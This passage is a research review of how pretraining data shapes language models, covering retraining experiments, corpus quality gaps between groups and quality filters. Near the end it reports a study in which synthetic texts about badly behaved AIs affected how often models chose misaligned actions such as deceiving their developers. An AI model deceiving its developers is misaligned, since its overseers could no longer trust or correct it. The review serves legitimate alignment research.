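1. Select test items that show the behavior at some point in training, such as facts the model has just learned.
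2. Find documents that match those items in the data the model saw just before that point.
3. Alter or replace those documents, go back to the earlier checkpoint and retrain on the altered data.

They compared the result with models that they retrained over the same stretch on the original data, because retraining on identical data doesn't give an identical model. Dividing the work among many processors introduces small random differences. For example, the original model had answered all the selected exam questions (described below) correctly, but models retrained on the same data answered only 78–90% of them correctly. Someone who compared the altered models with the original would have blamed the missing documents for that loss. The researchers therefore repeated every run three or five times.

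The study retrained OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters over short stretches early in training, when the models learned most of the facts. A fact counted as newly learned if the model got it right for the first time and kept getting it right up to a later checkpoint.

The first case study used simple facts with a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital, from 12 relations. Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that mentioned both names, which made up 0.5–4.7% of the data, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Accuracy on the newly learned facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the score from always giving the most common answer for each relation. It fell to about that level only when they replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, 17.3–43.7% of the documents.

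They also tried the reverse, taking facts that the model had originally learned one stretch later and moving the documents that mentioned both names into the earlier stretch. The model then got more of these facts right at the earlier point, though not all.

Two comparisons make this better evidence than Kandpal and colleagues' deletion of 30% of a corpus, which they didn't compare with a random deletion. First, accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, even when the researchers replaced more than 40% of the documents, though the model didn't know some of these facts yet and so couldn't lose them. Second, when the researchers replaced the matched documents with text about the same kind of relation but different names, such as another country and its capital, accuracy fell about as much as with unrelated text.

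The second case study by Nadkarni and colleagues, on gender and occupation, used WinoBias differently. The model read a sentence with two occupations and a pronoun, then chose which occupation the pronoun referred to. The researchers selected sentences that the model got right with the stereotyped pronoun and wrong with the other one. Then they replaced the stereotyped pronouns with pronouns of the opposite gender in documents that mentioned the occupations in those sentences. They did this separately for stereotypically male and female occupations.

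The swaps affected 4.5–12.1% of the documents but at most 0.7% of the tokens. They reduced the difference in accuracy between stereotyped and non-stereotyped sentences in both models and for both sets of occupations. The 1-billion-parameter model was initially more biased and showed a larger reduction. Because the model had to choose an occupation, a general preference for "her" wouldn't have improved its score. There is less evidence for the 7-billion-parameter model, which had only 29 suitable sentence pairs for male occupations and 18 for female ones.

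**Exam questions.** The last case study used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ. Many of these questions don't contain two names to count, so the researchers searched for relevant documents with BM25 and a text-embedding model. They replaced the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. The table shows accuracy on newly learned questions after retraining.

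| Model and test | Original data | BM25 matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 billion, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7 billion, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
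| 7 billion, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Replacing BM25 matches reduced accuracy more in every row, but accuracy still stayed more than 19 points above the last column. In early trials, replacing 2,000 documents per question instead of 1,000 made little difference. Moving relevant documents into the earlier stretch usually raised accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. With BM25 matches, the larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions it had not yet learned in its original training rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. The smaller model's accuracy on the corresponding MMLU questions rose only from 21.3% to 29.1%, barely better than always choosing the most common answer.

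### When the matched documents don't explain everything

In every case study on knowledge, the model still got many answers right without the matched documents. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest it may have learned from co-occurrences in earlier training data, which they left unchanged. It may also have combined documents, such as one linking Paris to the Seine and another linking the Seine to France.

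Poor matching is another likely reason. The researchers used GPT-5 to rate whether a sample of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. It rated between 9.8% and 61.3% of them as sufficient, depending on the test and the search method. These ratings agreed only moderately with a person's, but many of the replaced documents were fairly clearly just on a related topic. The search may also have missed documents that stated the answer.

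Nadkarni and colleagues point out that something can be a cause without being the only cause. If changing one property of the data changes the behavior, that property has a causal effect, even if accuracy doesn't fall to zero. The size of the change shows how strong the effect is. By this definition, co-occurrence helps cause the models to learn simple facts, even though they learned many of those facts without it.

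Like an influence score, the effect of altering text may be small because many other documents state the same fact. A small effect therefore shows that the behavior doesn't require the altered text, but the model may still have learned from it.

### Testing more than the direction of an effect

A language model will almost inevitably favor a phrase more after seeing it more often, so an experiment that only confirms this does little to explain why a behavior exists. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to go further in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* by testing a theory that predicts the relative sizes of the effects.

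English speakers say both "gave the books to the library" and "gave the library the books", but "donated the library the books" sounds wrong. According to a theory called *statistical preemption*, people learn this because they keep hearing "donated the books to the library" in situations where the other form would have worked equally well. A competing theory, *entrenchment*, holds that people avoid unfamiliar uses of a verb simply because they have heard the verb so often in other uses.

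Guo and colleagues measured a model's preference as

ΔS = S(unconventional form) − S(conventional form)

where S is the average *surprisal* per word. Surprisal is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability that the model gives a word, so less likely words have higher surprisal. A higher ΔS means that the model more strongly prefers the conventional form.

The researchers first compared 20 verbs that have one dominant alternative form with 20 that don't, matching the groups on overall frequency and four other properties. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, ΔS averaged 2.36 bits per word for verbs with a dominant alternative and 0.91 for verbs without one. Overall frequency couldn't explain this difference, because both groups were about equally frequent, but the verbs may have differed in ways the researchers didn't match.

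Next, they fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on 5,000 artificial sentences per condition, repeating each run with five random seeds. The conditions differed in how often ten verbs appeared in each form. Another ten verbs served as controls.

| Change in the fine-tuning data | Change in ΔS (bits per word) |
|---|---|
| Conventional form made three times as frequent | +0.73 |
| Both forms made equally frequent | −0.43 |
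| Unconventional form made three times as frequent | −0.29 |
| Control verbs, with balanced data | +0.03 |

Guo and colleagues argue that if the model responded only to frequency, tripling the unconventional form should have about the same effect as tripling the conventional one, in the opposite direction. Preemption theory predicts a smaller effect, because the conventional form is mainly responsible for blocking the unconventional one. Tripling the unconventional form had less than half the effect of tripling the conventional one.

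The reversed condition makes this a more demanding test, but its result has another plausible explanation. GPT-2 had already seen the conventional forms far more often in pretraining, so tripling them reinforced an existing preference, while tripling the unconventional forms worked against it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that changing one verb may affect similar verbs inside the model, although verbs outside the experiment showed no systematic change. Repeating the test on a model that had seen both forms equally often in pretraining would help separate preemption from existing preference.

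It is harder to explain why tripling the unconventional form reduced ΔS less than making the two forms equally frequent. If a verb takes its conventional form two thirds of the time, for example, tripling the unconventional form would make it more common than the conventional one. That should weaken the preference more than equality does, whether the preference comes from preemption or plain frequency. The paper also cites an article on judgments of frequency and duration as the source of one of its sets of human ratings on verbs, which is a reason to check its other details before relying on them.

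### Comparing the designs

The designs differ in the part of training they cover. Elazar and colleagues estimate the effect of an entire corpus on fully trained models, which is usually what people want to know, but their estimate depends on getting the causal graph and the adjustment right. The retraining experiments don't need a causal graph, but they measure the effect of only a short stretch of training. OLMo 2 might learn a fact in the next stretch that it failed to learn in this one, so replacing the documents may delay learning without preventing it. The pronoun swap in Pythia came at the end of training, so later text couldn't undo it, but the models had already been trained on the original pronouns for most of the run. Fine-tuning GPT-2 shows that a finished model still responds to the frequency of a verb form, but it doesn't show that frequency in the pretraining corpus caused the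 model's original preference.

| Design | Strongest conclusion it can support | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment without retraining | The effect of a statistic across the whole corpus, if the researchers have adjusted for every confounder | That no confounder is missing |
| Swapping pronouns throughout the end of pretraining | Changing pronoun frequency changes the answers | Whether the model changed a specific association or its general preference for a pronoun |
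| Replacing matched documents early in pretraining | Those documents affect what the model knows at the next checkpoint | How the finished model would differ |
| Fine-tuning with a reversed condition | A finished model responds unequally to changes in opposite directions | Whether the imbalance comes from the proposed mechanism or from pretraining |

Replacing whole documents has the same drawback as Kandpal and colleagues' deletions, which removed much more than the co-occurrences. It may also change the mix of topics and words. Swapping pronouns is more precise because it leaves nearly all of the text intact, but Nadkarni and colleagues warn that very small edits may change the model too little to measure.

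This tradeoff is likely to be worse for text quality than for word counts. None of these experiments changed how well a document was written. The pronoun swaps come closest, because they altered text about particular people and kept the rest. But a researcher can swap a pronoun without changing the rest of the sentence, while improving a badly written post means changing most of its words, and often its length and facts.

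## What a quality gap between groups in a corpus would mean

Researchers have to show that the text about a group is lower in quality before they can test whether it leads to worse answers. Besides counting names, they need a way to score quality and a rule for deciding which documents are fair to compare. A bad choice of either can make groups appear to differ when they don't.

### Text about a group, by its members and addressed to them

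Text can be about a group, addressed to it, or written by one of its members. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) draws this distinction for gender. For deaf people, examples would be a news report about them by a hearing journalist, a travel guide for deaf tourists, and a cooking blog by a deaf author who never mentions deafness. The causal claim concerns text *about* a group, because a model learns only from the words on the page. It can't connect the blog with deaf people if nothing in the blog identifies its author. The travel guide probably counts as text about deaf people, since it is likely to mention them throughout.

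Most research on quality scores concerns text *by* different groups, so it bears on the claim only indirectly. Text *about* a group is also hard to find automatically. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) analyzes how filters affect mentions of people from different backgrounds. It relies on entity linking, which misses people whom a text refers to only by nationality or pronoun. The databases used for entity linking also contain more men than women and more Westerners than people from formerly colonized countries.

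### Defining the gap

Let A be the group whose text may be worse, and B the group for comparison. The simplest measure uses the average quality, Q, of all documents that mention each group:

raw gap = E(Q | mentions B) − E(Q | mentions A)

A positive gap means that text about A scores lower. But the documents about A may cover different subjects or come from different kinds of website. The *corpus quality gap* compares documents of the same kind, k, and then averages over the kinds:

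corpus quality gap = Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> [E(Q | mentions B, kind k) − E(Q | mentions A, kind k)]

The weights w<sub>k</sub> sum to 1 and are the same for both groups. A kind might be a combination of topic, format and year, such as software tutorials from 2019. Holding the kind fixed removes it as a confounder, just as comparing equally famous people removed fame. Here too, researchers can adjust for too much. If writers put less effort into writing about A and therefore write shorter pages, comparing only pages of equal length would hide part of the gap.

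### The argument in four premises

The claim that lower-quality text about a group makes a model give worse answers is really an argument with several steps:

1. Documents that mention group A are of lower quality than comparable documents that mention group B.
2. Training on these documents makes the model continue a mention of A with worse text than a mention of B.
3. This tendency survives post-training and carries over to requests made for the group, such as a request to explain compound interest to a student from group A.
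4. This tendency, and not something else, produces a stated share of the *answer quality gap*, which is the difference in quality between a model's answers to the same request when only the group mentioned changes.

Premise 4 has to state what share of the gap in answer quality the corpus accounts for, because almost any feature of a corpus might have some tiny effect. If answers for A are one point worse on a five-point scale and the corpus accounts for a hundredth of a point, better text about A would barely improve the answers.

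The argument needs all four premises. Someone who thinks premise 1 is 70% likely, and that each later premise is 70% likely if the earlier ones hold, should think there is only about a 24% chance that all four are true.

### When the mix of pages produces the gap

In an invented corpus with an equal number of pages about each group, technical pages score 4 out of 5 for quality and news pages score 2, whichever group they mention.

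| | Technical pages | News pages | Mean of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% of pages, scoring 4 | 90% of pages, scoring 2 | 2.2 |
| Group B | 60% of pages, scoring 4 | 40% of pages, scoring 2 | 3.2 |
| Difference in score | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The raw gap is one point, but the corpus quality gap is zero because it is zero within each kind of page. The raw gap arises because there are fewer technical pages and more news pages about A.

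The mix of page types can also hide a gap in quality. Suppose A's technical pages score 3 and its news pages score 1, and 90% of its pages are technical. B's pages score as before, but only 10% of them are technical. A's mean is then 2.8 and B's is 2.2, so A has the higher mean even though its pages score a point lower than B's within each type.

A difference in the mix of news and technical pages could still affect a model. A base model that had learned the corpus in the table perfectly would continue an open-ended mention of A with a news page 90% of the time, and a mention of B with one 40% of the time, so the average quality of its continuations would differ by a point. The difference would disappear if the prompt made clear that a technical page should follow. Real models learn imperfectly, so some of the association between A and news might carry over into technical answers. The model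 would also have seen a sixth as many technical pages about A as about B, and models recall facts less reliably when fewer documents mention them.

There is good evidence that the overall mix of a corpus affects a model. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats and trained 1-billion-parameter models on different selections. The quality filter behind FineWeb-Edu raised average accuracy on nine tests from 51.6% to 54.2%. Matching only the filter's mix of topics and formats kept up to 84% of its benefit. For another popular filter, the mix alone did considerably worse, so that filter must also pick better pages within each kind. But these experiments changed the whole corpus's mix and tested general knowledge and common sense, so they don't show what happens when the mix differs between two groups.

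Even if a difference in mix made answers about A worse, premise 1 would still be false. The remedy would also be different, since A would need more technical pages rather than better-written ones.

### What a quality score measures

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so developers use classifiers to score them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the *educational-value classifier* that selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first rated 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The developers then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, using 410,000 pages for training and 50,000 for testing. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that score at least 3. At that cutoff, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%, a measure that penalizes both missed pages and wrongly accepted ones. The test treated Llama 3's ratings as correct, so this score doesn't measure agreement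 with human readers.

*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the rating instructions, changing them only to name the page's language. A page earns one point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it is full of advertisements, and another for touching on such topics loosely, perhaps in a disorganized or incoherent way. It earns a third point for introducing key concepts from school curricula and the fifth for being outstanding teaching material for schoolchildren. An accurate and well-written report on a local election could easily score 1 or 2, so a low score may mean that a page is badly written or only that it would be of little use in a classroom.

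*Reference-text classifiers* instead measure how closely a page resembles text that developers have chosen as good. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained one on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 ordinary web pages. The good examples were explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and answers to instructions. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the good examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages with extreme scores under the same setup and suggests that the classifier may have learned to treat news-article formatting as a sign of low quality.

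Other scorers respond to length and style. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that a classifier that used a set of instructions and answers as its reference tended to give shorter texts higher scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia. This changed the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decision from reject to accept for about 7% of them.

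Errors like these could produce the whole raw gap in the invented corpus. If the news pages deserved a 4 and the scorer took off two points because of their format, the true mean would be 4 for both groups. Comparing pages of the same kind fixes this problem, because the scorer makes the same deduction for A and B. It doesn't fix an error that depends on the group itself, such as a lower score for pages that contain certain names. To check for such an error, researchers could replace one group's name with the other's on a page and score both versions.

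### Scores for text by different groups

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) studied the quality filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3 by rebuilding it from the published description, with Wikipedia, books and popular web articles as examples of high-quality text. They scored 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools to census data.

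Schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas had higher average scores. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored 6.9 points lower on a 100-point scale than one in an entirely urban county, and a school in an area with twice the home values scored one point higher. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic made a much larger difference. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and each doubling of an article's length added 9 points. The main comparison of schools didn't adjust for topic, so urban schools might score higher partly because their students write more about national politics.

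Students at better-funded schools may also simply write better articles, in which case the filter would be picking up a real difference. Gururangan and colleagues therefore compared the filter's scores with other judgments of quality:

- **News.** They found no significant difference between 9,900 articles from factually reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. With samples this large, any difference they missed must be small.
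- **Essays.** On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' was only 0.12. The question the essay answered mattered far more. Essays about advertising scored 67 points higher than essays on the question used as the baseline.
- **Books.** Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than nonfiction and novels, and even lower than a collection of self-published fiction.

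These results make it hard to interpret the filter's scores as a measure of good writing. But nobody graded the students' articles, so the results don't show that the articles were equally good.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of authors. The researchers collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted the owners' interests, occupations and locations from it, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six filters assess quality, and four check whether the page is in English. In one simulation, the researchers removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages. If a filter's scores were unrelated to occupation, every occupation would lose about 10% of its pages, but under a filter modeled on GPT-3's, home inspectors lost 33% and realtors 24%.

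In a regression with several characteristics of each site, topic generally had a stronger effect than region or whether the site belonged to an individual, especially for the quality classifiers. In Eastern Asia, for example, 29.2% of sites fell into one topic, mostly pages about industrial products and equipment, that the filters tend to score low. Much of a low average score for the region could therefore come from the topics of its sites.

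Even after adjusting for topic, all four language filters gave pages from Asia lower scores than pages from any other continent. They sometimes failed to recognize text as English when it contained the names of local people, places or products, and they gave low scores to pages that combined English with another language. Researchers who measured quality in a corpus built with such a filter would therefore miss some of the region's good English text.

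Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, because few people state them on such pages. Like the school newspapers, the websites they studied show how filters treat text *by* a group, which may be quite different from text *about* it.

### Filters and text that mentions a group

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to premise 1 because it also looks at mentions. It analyzes C4, whose developers removed every document containing any word on a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated each document's dialect with a statistical model built from tweets. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

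The dialect labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 documents that the same statistical model had assigned to the dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the documents where the model was least confident, but in only 23% where it was most confident. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 42% therefore applies to a mixed set of documents, many of which may not be in the dialect.

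Dodge and colleagues checked which of 22 identity terms were most likely to appear in removed documents. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian" and "gay", ranked highest. The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed documents containing these two words and found that 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

Those harmless documents are a real loss, but the blocklist may still have raised the average quality of the remaining text about lesbians, since most of what it removed was offensive or sexual. A high removal rate is therefore no evidence for premise 1. Removal could even narrow the quality gap in the corpus while widening the gap in quantity.

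A more recent study of mentions has a similar limitation. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters for harmful content on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One filter, a list of sexual vocabulary, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The rates were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged.

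These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary sentences, because the researchers calculated them only on sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This also complicates comparisons between groups. If the other three filters rarely flag transgender mentions, nearly every such sentence in the set must be there because the sexual vocabulary list flagged it, so the list's rate will be high even if it rarely flags transgender mentions overall. A list of slurs did flag transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones. To find out which groups lose the most text, researchers would need the rates among all sentences that mention each group.

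### What is known about quality by group

Dodge and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on filtering, by counting positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish" or "Arab". Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab", a difference of 7.5 points. The difference was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. A model trained on C4 also associated "Jewish" with positive descriptions more often than it did "Arab", but the researchers say they have not shown a causal link.

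Comparing by newspaper is a simple way to hold the kind of document fixed, and it shows how much the result can depend on the source. But sentiment doesn't measure quality, since an excellent report on a war contains many negative words.

Deas and colleagues did ask people to judge quality, but in the sense of how faithfully C4 represents African American English. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts containing features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker and that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes, though they hardly agreed on which texts were stereotypical. They didn't rate comparable texts in other varieties of English, so their ratings can't be used to calculate a quality gap.

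*The FineWeb Datasets* briefly reports which words tend to appear near terms for gender, religion and age, such as "dating" near "christian", but does not give quality scores for each group. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared quality scores for similar documents that mention different groups, though a small one may exist. Premise 1 is therefore unproven. It may well be true for some groups, particularly those that the web mentions mostly in insults or pornography, but even then the difference could come largely from the mix of pages that mention them.

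Measuring the gap wouldn't require training a language model. Researchers could draw pages that mention each group from a public corpus such as FineWeb, the larger source of FineWeb-Edu, and sort them by topic and format with Wettig and colleagues' classifiers. They could then compare the groups' quality scores within each combination of topic and format. Because the scorers are unreliable, people should also rate a sample of the pages for accuracy and clarity, with the name of the group hidden where possible.

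Developers should measure the gap before and after filtering, because a filter can remove a raw gap without making the groups equal. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages about group A and 1,000 about group B, and a developer keeps only pages with a quality score of at least 3. The filter removes all the news pages, and every remaining page scores 4, so the raw gap falls from 1.0 to zero. But 600 pages about B remain, and only 100 about A.

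## Whether a model learns to write worse text after a group is mentioned

Even if the text about group A in a corpus is worse than comparable text about group B, a model trained on that corpus won't necessarily write worse text when a prompt mentions A (premise 2 of the argument). If it does, the tendency may not survive post-training or carry over to requests made for members of the group (premise 3). Experiments have shown that models can learn which cues come before good or bad text, but in most of these experiments the researchers added the cue themselves, as a label.

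### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, not good writing. A model predicts the next token of a rant more accurately once it has recognized the text as a rant. If q stands for a document's quality, the best possible prediction is

P(next token | text so far) = Σ<sub>q</sub> P(next token | q, text so far) P(q | text so far)

The ideal prediction is an average of how a good document would continue and how a bad one would, weighted by how likely each kind of document is. Training pushes a model's predictions toward this average, though the model doesn't have to calculate it explicitly. Learning any cue that distinguishes good documents from bad ones, including the name of a group, therefore helps the model predict text.

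A group's name is usually a weak cue that a document is badly written. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 50% of all documents are badly written, compared with 95% of those on a certain website and 60% of those that mention group A. Suppose also that well-written sentences are ten times as common in well-written documents as in badly written ones, and that the cues are independent given a document's quality.

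| What the model has read so far | Chance that the document is badly written |
|---|---|
| The website's address | 95% |
| Group A's name | 60% |
| Nothing | 50% |
| Group A's name and one well-written sentence | 13% |
| One well-written sentence | 9% |

The group's name makes a difference of ten points when the model has no other evidence, four points after one good sentence, and half a point after two. Training also provides little pressure to learn this cue, because using the name as a sign of quality would reduce surprisal over a whole document by at most 0.03 bits on average, compared with 0.7 bits for the website's address.

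The name of a group is a weaker sign of text quality than a web domain, a genre or writing style, because it can appear in scholarship, local news and insults alike. A domain usually identifies one publisher, and a genre such as the product review narrows down both content and style. Writing style shows quality directly, and each new sentence adds evidence. But group names appear in a great many documents, so a large model could still learn a small but consistent difference in the quality of the text that follows them.

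### Quality that shows in the text

Models learn to recognize quality without labels when the text itself reveals it. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model to predict the next character in records of real chess games. The model learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps it predict their moves because weak and strong players play differently. Karvonen then found a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to skill. Adding it while the model played raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times, so the model had been playing worse than it could.

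The same seems to happen with code and factual claims. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) notes that a model given low-quality code is likely to continue it with more low-quality code, even if the user wants something better. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models infer from the context whether a truthful or an untruthful kind of author is writing, then continue in the same way. It supports this with probes trained to predict from a model's internal representations whether the model's answer will be truthful.

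In all of these cases, the text contains samples of good or bad work, such as chess moves or lines of code, whereas a request that only mentions a group contains none.

### Labels for source and quality

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested the effect of labelling training text. They trained small models on synthetic biographies and estimated how much knowledge each model stored. One eighth of the training text was useful biographies, of people whose details each appeared 100 times. The rest was "junk", biographies of people drawn from a pool so large that most of them appeared once or not at all. The junk cut the models' capacity for the useful facts by a factor of up to 20. When they put the same special token, which they compare to a domain name such as wikipedia.org, in front of every useful biography, capacity fell only by a factor of two.

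This experiment measured how much a model learns from labeled text, not how well it writes after a label. The junk was no worse written than the useful biographies, because both followed the same sentence templates. It was junk only because the model saw each fact too rarely to learn it.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's real web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Putting a web address in front of a question could also influence the model's answers. The table shows accuracy without solved examples in the prompt.

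| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

On CommonsenseQA, the two addresses produced scores 7.3 points apart, mostly because the trivia site's address raised the score. The forum's address lowered scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points, and with 1,000 questions per test, a drop of a point or two could be chance. The corpus had already passed a quality filter, so it may have contained few pages from the forum. Still, if the address of such a notorious site lowers scores so little, the name of a group probably lowers them less.

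Replacing each domain with a random string worked just as well in training. A label therefore doesn't need to be meaningful, because the model can learn from the documents what kind of text the label goes with. Coarser labels helped less, and using only the ending of the address, such as "org", kept about half of the improvement. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also reports that detailed quality scores and domain labels helped more than coarse ones. A group's name covers such varied documents that it is closer to a coarse label like "org" than to a detailed one like "wikipedia.org".

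Korbak and colleagues labeled quality directly, marking each training sentence as good or bad according to an automatic toxicity score. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. When they started the model with the "good" label, the average toxicity of its text was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without labels. Labeling lines of Python code by whether they followed the language's style guide also reduced style violations. Labeling every sentence or line worked much better than labeling each document once, whereas a request may name a group only once.

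A label can also affect which statements a model absorbs. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model on made-up definitions, each saying that an alias such as "xyz" stood for a famous person, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Every definition began with one of two random strings. One string marked only definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other marked only definitions that did not. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on new definitions without any questions. Its later answers relied more on the new definitions that began with the string that had marked agreement.

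The difference was small but statistically significant, and it shrank when the strings became less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a string it had never seen than on those with the reliable string, and this result remains unexplained. If pretraining has a similar effect, a model that has seen many false statements about a group might learn less from the true ones. Its answers about the group would then be less accurate, even if they were just as well written.

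### From labels to ordinary mentions

Allen-Zhu and Li, Gao and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues all used explicit labels consistently and put them in a fixed place, usually right before the labeled text. In ordinary text, a group's name can appear anywhere in a document. It also indicates the document's topic, which usually affects the next words far more than a slight difference in average quality does. The experiments therefore show that a model can associate an arbitrary string with good or bad text, but not that it does so with group names in ordinary text.

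Labels may also change how a model uses other cues. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compares models trained with and without labels on artificial languages. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage. Tests on a model trained with labels therefore don't reliably show how an ordinary model responds to cues within the text.

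The standard model that Gao and colleagues trained without labels is a better guide. Putting a suitable web address in front of test questions barely changed its average score, from 55.7 to 55.8. But when the researchers prompted it with only "en.wikipedia.org" and let it write freely, its text became less toxic, presumably because of what it had learned from addresses that happened to appear in web pages. This fits the invented example above, because the test prompts also contained five solved questions, which gave the model far more information than the address did. A group's name probably matters most in short, open-ended prompts and very little in detailed ones.

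There is some evidence that ordinary mentions affect the content of what a model writes. Without any labels to learn from, the model trained on C4 associated "Jewish" with positive descriptions more often than it did "Arab", and the Pythia models changed their answers after the pronoun swap. But an association between two words is easier to learn than one between a name and the many small signs of careless writing.

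Low-quality text could also make a model worse in general. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, continued the pretraining of four models on junk posts from Twitter, and the models became worse at reasoning and at understanding long texts. A general decline would lower the quality of answers about A and B alike, whereas Premise 2 requires a decline that depends on which group the prompt mentions.

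### How text about AI systems affects AI assistants

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closer to testing ordinary mentions. They varied the text about one "group", AI systems, in the pretraining corpus and attached no labels. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1% of the tokens came from synthetic text, such as news articles and stories, in which AIs behaved either well or badly. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as deceiving its developers.

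| Training text | Misaligned choices in scenarios like those in the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that unlabeled descriptions can change a model's behavior, but the negative descriptions had only a small effect. They raised misaligned choices by six points in familiar scenarios and made no difference in the others, possibly because the ordinary corpus already contained plenty of negative text about AI. Removing most text about AI had a larger effect, but it changed the amount of that text as well as its tone. The positive documents had a far larger effect than either. If the same is true for groups of people, adding good text about a group may help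 more than removing bad text.

The comparison with groups of people is loose, however. The documents differed in how the AIs in them behaved, not in how well the documents were written. The model was also told that it *was* an AI assistant, so it could imitate the AIs it had read about. When a user asks a model to explain compound interest to a student from group A, the user isn't asking it to play the student.

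Tice and colleagues then post-trained all the models in the same way, with supervised fine-tuning on conversations followed by training on preferences between answers. The positive documents still made a difference afterward. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model whose training text included positive documents chose it 9% of the time.

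After post-training, the model trained on the negative documents chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior early in training may make it easier for post-training to suppress. When they added negative documents only late in pretraining, some of the increase in misaligned actions survived post-training. They trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning, so small differences may not be reliable. But the result is a reason not to assume that worse text always leads to a worse assistant.

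### What survives post-training

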